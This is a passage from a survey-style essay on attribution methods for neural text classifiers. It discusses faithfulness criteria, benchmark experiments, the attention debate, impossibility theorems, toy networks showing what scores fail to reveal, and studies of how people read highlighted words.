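To find the source of such reversals, Shanklin and colleagues break each criterion down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published criteria in this form. Two check whether attribution scores match changes in the output. Three check whether disturbing the chosen features changes the output, and the other three check whether the chosen features can maintain the output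 or whether the other features can change without affecting it. All eight use only the model's outputs, so none checks what a hidden state represents.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria differ because each exactly measures a different quantity, not because some are inaccurate. The problem, in their view, is that the explanation's claim is unspecified. A list of highlighted words can mean that the prediction depends on those words or that the words would be enough to produce it. An explanation is faithful only if its claim is correct, so someone has to decide which claim is meant before faithfulness can be judged.

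They propose basing that decision on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose. They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, which must give the principal reasons for the rejection. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, which compare the applicant with an approved reference profile. The profile plays the same role as the baseline in a text explanation. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short and because official guidance gives, as one example, a comparison with applicants at or just above the passing score.

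Their analysis does not settle how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 evenly between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

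The same reasoning can guide the choice for text. If a hate-speech classifier blocks a post, someone who wants to edit it needs to know whether it would pass without certain words, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures. Sufficiency is more useful to a moderator who will read only the highlighted words. When nobody has specified a use, as with a general keyword list, there is little reason to prefer either.

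### Planted shortcuts with known answers

Bastings and colleagues avoided the choice between criteria by training classifiers whose most important words they already knew. They used two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and the longer IMDB, and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They added 20% more examples to each dataset by copying existing texts, inserting special tokens and setting the label by a rule. Under the simplest rule, the token "#0" meant class 0 and "#1" meant class 1. Under a second rule, these tokens determined the label only if another special token was also present. Under a third, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label.

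The researchers then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, every classifier trained on the mixed data reached at least 99.7% accuracy. Classifiers trained on the original data reached 50%, the same as guessing, so nothing else in those texts gave the label away. A faithful method should therefore put the planted tokens at the top of its ranking. Precision is the share of the top one or two places that the planted tokens occupy. On SST-2, the results for BERT and for an LSTM included these:

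| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

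Gradient length is the length of the gradient vector at a token, without multiplying it by the embedding. It was nearly perfect for BERT on all three datasets, where its lowest precision was 0.87. For the LSTM, it often ranked one of the two planted tokens first and the other far down. On the toxicity comments, a reader would have had to go down the ranking an average of 26 tokens to find both tokens of the context rule.

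Precision depended heavily on details that researchers often leave unreported. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient vector, instead of taking its length, reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. For integrated gradients on BERT, the precision for the ordered pair in SST-2 was 0.71 with a baseline of mask tokens and 0.14 with a baseline of padding tokens, which normally fill unused space at the end of a text. The Turku keyword lists come from integrated gradients with a placeholder baseline. Bastings and colleagues did not test XLM-R, the transformer behind those lists, so it is unclear how well the method works on that model. Repeating the training 100 times does not rule out errors caused by the baseline, because they can recur in every run.

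Gradient length has a serious drawback for making keyword lists. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word supports a class or counts against it. The test was also easier than real cases because the planted tokens were new symbols that decided the label with certainty, whereas a word like "refund" only makes one label more likely. Missing a planted token is a clear failure, but a method that finds it may still score ordinary words wrongly. Each result also comes from a single trained model.

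### Retrained and untrained networks

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, compared the scores a method gives for different networks. They fine-tuned four transformers on four datasets, then repeated the fine-tuning with different random starting values in the layers above the pretrained part. The two versions of each classifier gave the same prediction for the great majority of inputs. The researchers also made an "untrained" version by replacing the trained values in those upper layers with random ones.

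For texts on which both networks predicted the same class, they took the quarter of the tokens with the highest scores under each network and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. In a text of 20 tokens, two sets of five with four tokens in common have an overlap of 4/6, or 67%. The averages over the 16 combinations of transformer and dataset were:

| Method | Trained and retrained | Trained and untrained |
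|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that the methods fail the comparison between trained networks, because networks that behave alike should get the same scores. But these networks were not strictly functionally equivalent. Networks that predict the same class for whole texts can still assign different probabilities or react differently to texts with missing words. KernelSHAP uses only outputs, so if two networks gave identical outputs for every altered text, their exact Shapley values would be identical too. The overlap of only 65% must therefore come from real differences in behaviour, random sampling in KernelSHAP, or both. Some of the instability of the Turku keywords between runs probably has the same cause.

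The second column is more troubling for the gradient methods, because their top tokens hardly depended on whether the decision layers had learned the task. This is possibly because the "untrained" networks kept the transformer below those layers, which already responds more strongly to some words than to others. If so, gradient scores largely reflect the transformer's general sensitivity to words, and only partly how the classifier uses them.

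Zafar and colleagues also measured the share of tokens they had to replace, starting with the highest-scoring one, before the prediction changed. They call this share infidelity, a name Yeh and colleagues use for a different measure. For the trained BERT classifier on SST-2, it was 22% with KernelSHAP, 38% with integrated gradients, 50% with gradient length and 61% with a random order. All the methods also beat a random order on the untrained networks, which Zafar and colleagues count as a second failure. That seems too harsh, because an untrained network still computes its output from the words, and a faithful method should identify the words that affect it. The result does show that a good score on this measure is no evidence that the network has learned anything sensible.

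### The debate about attention

Many classifiers compute attention weights as part of their normal operation, and for several years researchers read these weights as ready-made explanations. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) examined classifiers whose last step before the decision multiplies each hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1, and a hidden state with a weight of 0.5 seems to matter more than one with a weight of 0.1.

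Serrano and Smith tested this by setting weights to zero in trained classifiers of reviews and Yahoo Answers questions. They rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is set to zero, the other two become 0.6 and 0.4. This keeps the combined vector from shrinking to a size that did not occur in training.

Erasing the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, but in the great majority of cases the decision stayed the same. The researchers then erased weights one after another until the decision changed, following either the order given by the attention weights or an order based on the gradient for each weight. For every classifier whose hidden states included context, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6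 to 1. The researchers often had to erase a large share of the weights, including many tiny ones, before the decision changed.

Decisions changed later when the hidden states contained more context. They changed latest when a recurrent network had read the whole text first, earlier when each hidden state covered only a few neighbouring words, and earliest when the weights applied directly to word embeddings. In the last case, attention was about as good a guide as gradients, or better. Serrano and Smith suggest that the recurrent network spreads the evidence from a few informative words over many hidden states. A high weight at "refund" would then apply to a state that also carries information from other words, and erasing that weight would not erase the influence of "refund".

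Also in 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*, which reported that very different attention weights often led to almost the same output. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a second explanation does not refute the first. Their argument is sound, but it does not apply to the erasure results, which concern the weights the classifiers actually used.

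These experiments used a single attention layer at the end of a network, so they do not transfer directly to transformers, which have many attention layers. Similar caution still applies to transformers, because Xiao and colleagues found in 2023 that large language models attend strongly to the first tokens of a text whatever those tokens mean.

### Preferences for positions and punctuation

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested what attribution methods do when the text carries no information about its label. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and gave them random labels. They fine-tuned BERT and its newer relative ModernBERT on 8,000 of these sequences, ten times each with different random seeds. As intended, the classifiers did no better than chance on new sequences. With no real signal, the highest-scoring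 token should appear equally often at each of the 20 positions.

The spread was uneven. The researchers measured its difference from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT, the plain gradient, without multiplication by the input, scored 0.39, 0.53 and 0.44 on the three artificial datasets, while integrated gradients scored 0.15, 0.11 and 0.23. With ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token in the strings of full stops and commas. Integrated gradients gave more even results across positions but favoured full stops over commas. Overall, ModernBERT's explanations had less position bias than BERT's but more lexical bias, which is bias towards particular tokens.

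The random seed and the pretrained model both affected these preferences. But the methods also differed on the same trained classifier, so the classifier can't be the only cause. The methods whose choices differed most from the others' also tended to be furthest from an even spread. Kamp and colleagues cautiously take this as a sign that an outlier among methods deserves less trust.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not detect any of this. Both stayed close to zero for every method, including the plain gradient, because removing a token cannot change the output much if the output hardly depends on any token. A keyword procedure that takes the top 20 words from each text will always return 20 words, even when all the effects are negligible. If the classifier has learned little, those words may reflect how the attribution method tends to assign scores.

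A second experiment used real sentences and classifiers that recognized statements about causes with F1 scores above 98%. Each text consisted of three sentences, all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six possible orders. If order played no role, the highest-scoring word would come from each position equally often. BERT's explanations were slightly biased towards the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. ModernBERT's were more even, though on causal texts one Shapley-based method had a bias of 0.11 and LIME only 0.01. Some of this bias may come from the classifier itself, which could rely more on late sentences although it was trained on every order.

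The plain gradient's poor results are compatible with its success with planted shortcuts in BERT if it detects strong signals well but gives high scores to certain positions when the signal is weak. None of these studies tested that explanation directly. Most ordinary keywords lie between a token that decides the label and one that has no effect, and neither experiment covers that range.

### Unnatural texts and circular tests

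Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the token-replacement measure all require texts with words missing, so the earlier warning about unnatural inputs applies to them too. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building classifiers that detect altered inputs and pass them to a second model. LIME and SHAP then describe the second model, although it plays no part in decisions about natural inputs. Ordinary classifiers have no such detector, but the attack shows that a classifier can behave differently on altered texts than on real ones.

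One reply is to make altered texts familiar to the classifier. Peter Hase, Harry Xie and Mohit Bansal proposed in 2021 to train classifiers on texts with words masked out, and Andreas Madsen, Siva Reddy and Sarath Chandar developed the idea further in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023). The experiments of Bastings and colleagues offer some indirect support. For BERT, LIME usually found more planted tokens when it replaced words with the "unknown word" token than with the mask token. For the context rule on SST-2, for example, precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect that this is because fine-tuning had included the unknown-word token but not the mask token. However, masking during training produces a different classifier. A company can adopt the method for its next model, but the results won't show whether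 explanations of its current one were faithful.

Another approach, which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2019, removes the highest-scoring features from all the data and trains a new network on what remains, so the altered inputs resemble the data it was trained on. But if the new network performs well, it may have learned to use other features, and the original may still have depended on the removed ones.

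Ju and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Deleting one word and measuring the change in output is a faithfulness test, but it is also the simplest attribution method. The test therefore measures how closely one attribution method agrees with another. To demonstrate the effect, they compared three methods on a BERT classifier for SST-2. Leave-one-out deletes a word, Marg averages over likely replacements for it, and HEDGE replaces the other words with padding tokens. The test altered 20% of each text's words, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded the average drop in probability:

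| Method | Test deletes the words | Test replaces them with likely words |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 |

A larger drop counts as better, so each of the first two methods scores best on the test that resembles it. HEDGE came last in both. Ju and colleagues then designed a test to suit HEDGE that replaces the low-scoring words with padding, and HEDGE came first with 0.978, ahead of 0.935 and 0.928. They conclude that nobody should use such tests to rank attribution methods.

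Shanklin and colleagues' account leads to a milder conclusion. If a user wants to know what would happen after deleting a word, a test that deletes words measures the right thing, and leave-one-out does well because it measures the same thing. The circularity does harm when researchers pick the alteration for convenience and present the best-scoring method as faithful in general.

Ju and colleagues give a similar warning about tests that reword a text slightly and expect the scores to stay the same. They built a classifier that first selects about 20% of the words and then decides from those alone, so they could see which words it used. By changing 10% of the words in SST-2 sentences, mostly to synonyms, they could make it select an entirely different set of words in 31.8% of cases without changing its decision. Scores that stayed the same for those sentences would have been wrong. Comparisons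 between retrained networks have the same problem, because the networks can agree on a label for different reasons.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim, 2024) proves that some attribution scores cannot answer certain questions, even when they are calculated perfectly. The theorems apply to methods that, like integrated gradients and Shapley values, are both complete and linear. Completeness has the meaning introduced with integrated gradients. Linearity means that if two networks are added together, the scores for the combined network are the sum of the scores for each.

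The theorems also assume that the network could be any member of a rich class of functions, such as neural networks. Under these conditions, a person who sees only the scores cannot reliably infer how the output would respond to changes near the given input. For any rule for making such inferences, the rates of correct positive and correct negative answers add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than random guessing.

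Integrated gradients from an empty text and Shapley values both give the "not good" network scores of 0 for "good" and −1 for "not". A second network, which ignores "good" and outputs −1 whenever "not" is present, gets the same scores from both methods. Both networks output −1 for "not good", but deleting "good" raises the first network's output to 0 and leaves the second's at −1. The two networks therefore can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

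The scores still divide up the output difference exactly as defined, so the theorems do not make them false. The theorems do not cover removal or plain gradients, because these methods are not complete. They also do not apply when the classifier is known to have a simple form, such as bag-of-words, where a score of 0 for a word that is present does mean that the word has no effect. Finally, the theorems describe the worst case over a whole class of networks, and the scores are often more reliable on trained classifiers. For example, integrated gradients with a zero baseline identified the single planted token in the LSTM almost every time.

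Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. To find out whether a classifier would still classify a set of complaints as negative without the word "refund", a researcher can delete the word from each complaint and count how many decisions change. This takes only one extra run per text, but it again raises the problem of texts with missing words.

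## Why a faithful score does not say what the network represents

Attribution scores would leave open what the network represents when it processes a word even if researchers had solved every problem with faithfulness, so that they agreed on the question and the baseline, no altered text was unnatural, and every score was exact. Three examples show why, using networks small enough for a reader to check each score by hand.

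### One cuisine or all of them

Networks A and B score restaurant reviews, and both add 1 for "best". Network A adds another 1 for any word that names a cuisine, while B does so only for "Mexican".

| Text | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 |
| "best" | 1 | 1 |
| "Mexican" | 1 | 1 |
| "best Mexican" | 2 | 2 |
| "best Indian" | 2 | 1 |

The first four rows contain every text that deleting words from "best Mexican" can produce. The networks agree on all four, so their Shapley values are also the same, 1 for each word. These values pass the deletion tests perfectly, with zero infidelity for both networks whichever words the test deletes. Yet the networks disagree about "best Indian", and a reader could not have learned this from the scores for "best Mexican".

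Keyword lists can help here because they draw on many texts. Network A's list would include "Indian" and "Thai" if the reviews mentioned them. But both networks would produce the same list if the reviews came from a town with only Mexican restaurants.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, describes the same problem in a real classifier. The classifier predicted the type of answer a question called for, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. Most of the high-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for numbers. But in a question that began "did charles oakley play more minutes", the word "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer. Sundararajan and colleagues rightly called this an undesirable correlation. The score does not show whether the network responds to this one name, to first names in general, or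 to any person mentioned after "did". If a developer added more questions about people called Charles to the training data, that might correct the first kind of response but not the other two.

### The same outputs from different hidden units

The next two networks count how often "good" and "great" occur in a text. The first adds both counts in a single hidden unit and doubles the result:

h = max(0, good + great)

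score = 2 × h

The second has a separate unit for each word and doubles each one:

h1 = max(0, good)

h2 = max(0, great)

score = 2 × h1 + 2 × h2

A word cannot occur fewer than zero times, so the two networks give the same score to every possible text. For example, both give "A good phone with a great screen" a 4. Networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs are called functionally equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give such networks identical attribution scores, a requirement they call implementation invariance. They reason that attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, which is defined without reference to how the network is built.

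Integrated gradients meets the requirement because a gradient depends only on how the output changes with the input, not on the steps in between. Exact Shapley values also meet it because they use only outputs. For the phone review, both methods therefore give "good" and "great" 2 each in either network. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that the requirement exists because attribution scores might otherwise carry information about a network's architecture. Someone who wants to know what happens inside the network is looking for that kind of information.

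Switching off the unit that responds to "good" shows how the two networks differ, because it also removes the effect of "great" in the first network but not in the second.

Retraining can have a similar effect. Suppose a company finds that its customers mostly use "good" sarcastically, as in "good luck getting a refund". It collects texts that contain "good" but not "great" and retrains only the output layer on them, until "good" scores −1. The first network has only one output weight to adjust, so the score for "great" changes too. In the second network, h2 is zero in all the new texts, so retraining doesn't change its weight.

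| Change to the network | Score of "great" with one shared unit | Score of "great" with two units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Switch off the unit for "good" | 0 | 2 |
| Retrain the output layer until "good" scores −1 | −1 | 2 |

No attribution method that satisfies implementation invariance could have predicted the last two rows, because the original networks are indistinguishable to it.

### Methods that look inside but return one number

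Layer-wise relevance propagation, which works through the hidden units, can break implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this with a pair of networks that have two inputs:

f = max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))

g = max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

The two networks differ only in where they subtract 1. When x1 is below 1, this affects the intermediate values, but both networks output zero. For x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, both output 1, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros gives 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2 in both. The version of LRP that spreads constants evenly over the inputs gives 2.5 and −1.5 in the first network, and 2 and −1 in the second.

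The different LRP scores show that the networks differ internally, but a reader could not work out from 2.5 and −1.5 what the difference is. The networks for "good" and "great" also differ internally, but for the phone review LRP gives both words a score of 2 in each network. In the network with a shared unit, LRP assigns that unit a relevance of 4 and divides it equally between the words. In the network with separate units, LRP assigns 2 to each unit and passes it to the corresponding word.

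Attention weights also come from inside the network, and they too reduce each word to one number. They may miss some of a word's influence. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a word in an LSTM with attention can also affect the output through the network's memory cell and recurrent state.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their paper's conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network".

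### A word that cancels an advertisement

In the third example, a review site inserts the same advertisement into half of its good reviews and half of its bad ones. The advertisement contains "great" once and "sponsored" once. Reviewers themselves write "great" once in every good review and never in a bad one, and they never write "sponsored". A linear classifier can then identify the good reviews perfectly by subtracting the count of "sponsored" from the count of "great":

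| Review | "great" | "sponsored" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, no advertisement | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Good, with advertisement | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad, no advertisement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, with advertisement | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Sponsored" is equally common in good and bad reviews, so the word alone doesn't help tell them apart. But without it, the classifier could not distinguish a good review with no advertisement from a bad review with one, since both contain "great" once. If the site has equal numbers of good and bad reviews, accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%.

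Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, analysed a numerical version of this example. They divide the input into the signal, which carries information about the answer, and the distractor, which obscures it. The weights have to cancel the distractor, so the distractor largely determines them. If the advertisement contained "great" twice, the weight of "sponsored" would have to be −2 instead of −1, even though the word would be no more typical of bad reviews. In their words, the weights show "how to extract the signal, not what the signal is".

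Removal, integrated gradients from an empty text and Shapley values all give "sponsored" an attribution score of −1 when it occurs. This is faithful, because deleting the word raises the class score by 1. The attribution score is still likely to mislead readers into thinking that the classifier treats sponsorship as a bad sign. Reviews with the advertisement have an average class score of 0.5, the same as reviews without it, and adding or removing the whole advertisement doesn't change the class score. It changes only if someone deletes "sponsored" and leaves the advertisement's "great", which produces a text that never occurs on the site.

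Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call an input like "sponsored" a suppressor variable because it improves the predictions without being associated with the class itself. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model may need the patient's age to correct for this. Similarly, a hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be exploiting that information or removing the influence of sex from some other variable. An auditor would want to respond differently to these two cases.

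Haufe and colleagues report that gradients, LRP, LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values can all give suppressors non-zero scores, although for Shapley values this may depend on how the method treats absent features. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for these scores and finds that several methods fail to give the suppressor a score of zero when the inputs are correlated. Faithfulness tests do not expose this problem. Removing "sponsored" lowers the classifier's accuracy, so a method that gives the word a high score appears to pass.

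Haufe and colleagues consider this a fault in the attribution methods, because people use the scores to draw conclusions about the data, and a suppressor has no association with the class. But the score of −1 accurately describes how the classifier uses the word. The mistake is to read it as a description of what the word stands for.

The training data can change the right interpretation even if the network stays the same. On a second site, with no advertisements, reviewers might write "sponsored" only when they complain about paid search results. A classifier trained on that site could learn the same weights, +1 for "great" and −1 for "sponsored", but there "sponsored" would be evidence of a bad review. The two classifiers would have identical parameters, so even a complete description of how they work internally would not be enough to tell which one was using "sponsored" to cancel the praise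 in an advertisement.

Kindermans and colleagues propose PatternAttribution, which estimates from data how each input varies with the output and multiplies that estimate by the weight. "Sponsored" would get 0 on the first site, where it does not vary with the output, and a non-zero score on the second. Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt (2018), in *Learning Explanations from Language Data*, applied the method to a convolutional network that classified Amazon reviews with an F1 score of 0.875. The method highlighted pairs of words with clear sentiment and gave little weight to stop words. Harbecke and colleagues judged the results by inspecting examples, so their evidence concerns plausibility more than faithfulness.

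PatternAttribution measures something different from the other methods, and its score of 0 can also mislead. A reader might take it to mean that the classifier would work just as well without "sponsored". They also couldn't tell from either 0 or −1 that the classifier subtracts the word to cancel the effect of an advertisement.

### What readers have to guess

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that attribution leaves a gap that readers tend to fill with their own assumptions. They start from psychological research on how people explain one another's actions. In their terms, people distinguish how someone sees a situation (the internal representation) from what made them see it that way (the representation causes). External causes affect what happens without affecting how the person sees it. People also tend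 to explain an event by comparing it with an alternative, the contrast case.

The paper illustrates these concepts with a self-driving car that crashes into a wall:

| Concept | In the example |
|---|---|
| Internal representation | The car's software represents the speed limit as 50 km/h |
| Representation causes | The sign, which actually gives a limit of 20 km/h, and debris on the camera |
| External cause | An unseen bump that throws the car off the road |
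| Contrast case | With a clean camera, the software would have read the sign correctly |

An explanation that mentioned only the sign would leave out how the software read it. Jacovi and colleagues argue that attribution scores have the same defect. The scores identify a cause of the representation, such as a word in the text, but leave the reader to guess what the representation is.

Their example for text is the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!", which inspired networks A and B above. An explanation that highlights a phrase in it does not show what the classifier represents there. The reader also cannot tell whether to compare the phrase with "Best Indian", which changes the country, or with "Best fish", which changes the type of food. Similarly, if "she" has a high score, readers may assume that the classifier uses the word as a sign of gender, when it actually relies on which person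 the pronoun refers to. Their predictions will then fail on texts in which "she" refers to someone else.

Methods that find concepts in hidden states have the opposite limitation, since they identify what the network represents but not what in the input caused it. If such a method shows that an image classifier detected whiskers in a photo of a cat, the cause could be long blades of grass in the background, although viewers will probably assume it was the cat's whiskers.

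Jacovi and colleagues identified these failures by analysing the methods, not by testing experimentally how readers interpret them. They deliberately leave "internal representation" undefined because they study what people attribute to AI systems, whether or not those people are right. Their analysis therefore supports the claim that readers will look for a representation, but it cannot establish whether a given classifier has one.

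Their standard for a successful explanation is also too weak to settle what a network represents. They count an explanation as successful if nothing the reader later observes the system do conflicts with the reader's understanding. In the phone review example, a reader might believe that "good" and "great" share a hidden unit when the network has a separate unit for each. The network's outputs would never contradict that belief, so the explanation would count as successful even though the belief was false.

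### How people read highlighted words

Explanation tools usually display attribution scores as highlights, with a stronger colour for a higher score. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read these colours as intended. The researchers showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from reviews and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. They chose the colours at random instead of taking them from a classifier, which allowed them to separate the influence of colour from that of the words.

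Colour had by far the strongest effect on the 7,500 ratings. Ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have larger coloured areas. They were higher for strongly positive or negative words too, which suggests that participants were partly rating how important the word was to them rather than to the AI. One participant gave a full stop a 3, even though the AI had marked it red, because they could not see why it would matter.

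Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task and confirmed the effects of colour, word length and sentence length. Word length also affected ratings in a third study, which used scores from integrated gradients. Showing the scores as bar charts instead of colours removed the effect of word length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found that the colours of adjacent words also affect ratings.

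Some comments in the first study went beyond how important each word was. One participant noticed that the spaces between words had no colour and inferred that the AI was judging "it" separately from the phrase "care of it". Another wrote that the AI probably had not noticed a person's last name. Both were describing how a model had processed the text, although no model had processed it. These are only two comments, but they are the kind of guess that Jacovi and colleagues predict.

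People shown which words influenced a classifier sometimes also ask why those words matter. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting fake reviews, most participants judged word highlighting negatively. One asked for a short note beside the highlights explaining why the words were relevant. Participants also interpreted the highlights in two ways, as information about the review and as information about what the AI had considered.

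If highlights conveyed how a classifier works, they should help people predict its decisions on new texts. The evidence for this is weak:

- *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected over 2,100 responses and compared five types of explanation. LIME helped people predict a classifier of tabular data. For text, no method clearly improved both predictions for new inputs and predictions of what would happen after a change to an input.
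- *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) gave 30 crowdworkers 60 film reviews each, with explanations for 40 of them. The explanations did not definitively help the crowdworkers predict the classifier's decisions. Half of the reviews were ones the classifier had got wrong, so that participants could not do well simply by judging the sentiment themselves.
- *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used a language model in place of human readers. Descriptions of the highest-scoring words produced almost no improvement, or made the predictions worse. Whole sentences with high scores helped more, perhaps because they kept some of the context.

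Highlights may still make people more confident in a model's predictions. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) cites an earlier experiment in which highlighted words increased people's trust in a machine's predictions even when the words were random.

These studies fit the idea that word scores leave out something readers need, but they do not prove that the missing part is what the network represents. Participants may have seen too few examples to learn how the classifier behaved, or the scores may have been unfaithful. None of the experiments compared readers who knew what a network represented with readers who had to guess.

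### Would replacing words settle the matter?

An obvious objection is that changing the text can easily close the gap. A researcher can replace "Mexican" with "Indian" as well as deleting it. Network A still gives a score of 2 and network B gives 1, so a single extra run is enough to distinguish them. Jacovi and colleagues recommend exploring such contrast cases, and *Evaluating Explanations* suggests letting people try their own inputs.

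Replacing words is a good test for the first example, although one replacement is rarely enough. A score of 2 for "best Indian" is consistent with a network that responds to cuisines, but also with one that responds to nationalities. Testing "best Canadian" might distinguish between these possibilities, and "best vegan" might show whether the network responds to types of food more broadly. The researcher has to think of each possibility before testing it.

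Suppose the replacements established that network A adds 1 for every cuisine word and for no other word except "best". It might do this with one hidden unit that responds to all cuisine words, or with a separate unit for each word. As with "good" and "great", no replacement can tell these two designs apart, because functionally equivalent networks give the same output for every text.

Replacement does not resolve the third example either, because the classifiers from the two review sites are identical and respond the same way to any text. To find out whether "sponsored" cancels an advertisement, someone would have to look at the reviews used for training.

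### Do internal differences matter if the outputs are the same?

A second objection is that, even if all this is true, it doesn't matter how two networks work if they give the same output for every text. Sundararajan and colleagues come close to this position when they call the differences between such networks "unimportant aspects of the models". They point out that a network often has more parameters than it needs, so training can produce different parameter values for the same function depending on the initial values. They consider it undesirable for attribution scores to vary for this reason.

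A faithful attribution score is enough for dividing up the credit for an output. A customer who wants to know why a classifier rejected a review gains nothing from learning whether "good" and "great" share a unit. The same is true for anyone who only needs to know what a classifier will decide, as long as nobody changes it.

But developers do change classifiers. They fine-tune them on new examples and may alter hidden states to remove an unwanted behaviour. As the sarcastic-review example showed, the same retraining can affect two networks differently even if their outputs were identical beforehand. A developer who knew that "good" and "great" shared a unit could expect the side effect and include texts with "great" in the new training data.

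In practice, researchers also can't confirm that two large classifiers agree on every possible text, because they can only compare them on the texts they have. Networks A and B would look equivalent on a test set where the only cuisine is Mexican, but examining their hidden units might reveal the difference before a customer wrote about an Indian restaurant.

The objection is also irrelevant to whether a network represents "good" and "great" together, which is a question about its hidden states even if the answer has no effect on today's outputs. A shared unit would not fully answer that question, because the unit might represent praise or an informal style in which both words are common. The two formulas for the network would look the same in either case.

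## What keywords do inside convolutional and recurrent classifiers

Researchers have traced keywords from the input to the class score in two older kinds of text classifier, convolutional and recurrent networks. These networks suit this work because every word's influence has to pass through a bottleneck. A convolutional network keeps only the highest value of each filter, while a recurrent network that reads from left to right carries all earlier words in a single hidden state, which it updates with each new word.

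### What a filter passes on

According to the usual account of convolutional classifiers, each filter detects one family of phrases, max-pooling keeps the best match in the text, and the output layer uses those matches to classify the text. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) examined this account in small networks trained on reviews of films, electronics and local businesses. The networks had 10 or 50 filters, each covering two, three or four words.

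The output layer receives only each filter's highest score, not the phrases. Some phrase always has the highest score, even if none in the text matches the filter well. In a favourable review of an electronics product, for example, "good protection" had the highest score for a filter that counts towards "negative".

Jacovi and colleagues call such phrases accidental and looked for a threshold to separate them from the others. They assigned each filter to the class for which it had the largest output weight. Each filter's threshold was the lowest value above which the network predicted that class for at least 75% of the texts. They then set every value below its filter's threshold to zero. On film reviews, this removed about 44% of the values, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its values, so it was apparently not useful for the classification.

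This test is an intervention, meaning that it changes a hidden state to see how the output changes. The result supports the idea that the network ignores low values, which a correlation between the values and the decisions could not have established. A tool that highlights every phrase selected by max-pooling will therefore highlight many that do not affect the decision.

### One filter, several kinds of phrase

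A filter that covers three words has separate weights for each position, so its score is the sum of three word scores. The following phrases all passed the threshold of one filter in the Yelp network, which classified reviews of local businesses:

| Phrase | First word | Second word | Third word | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 |
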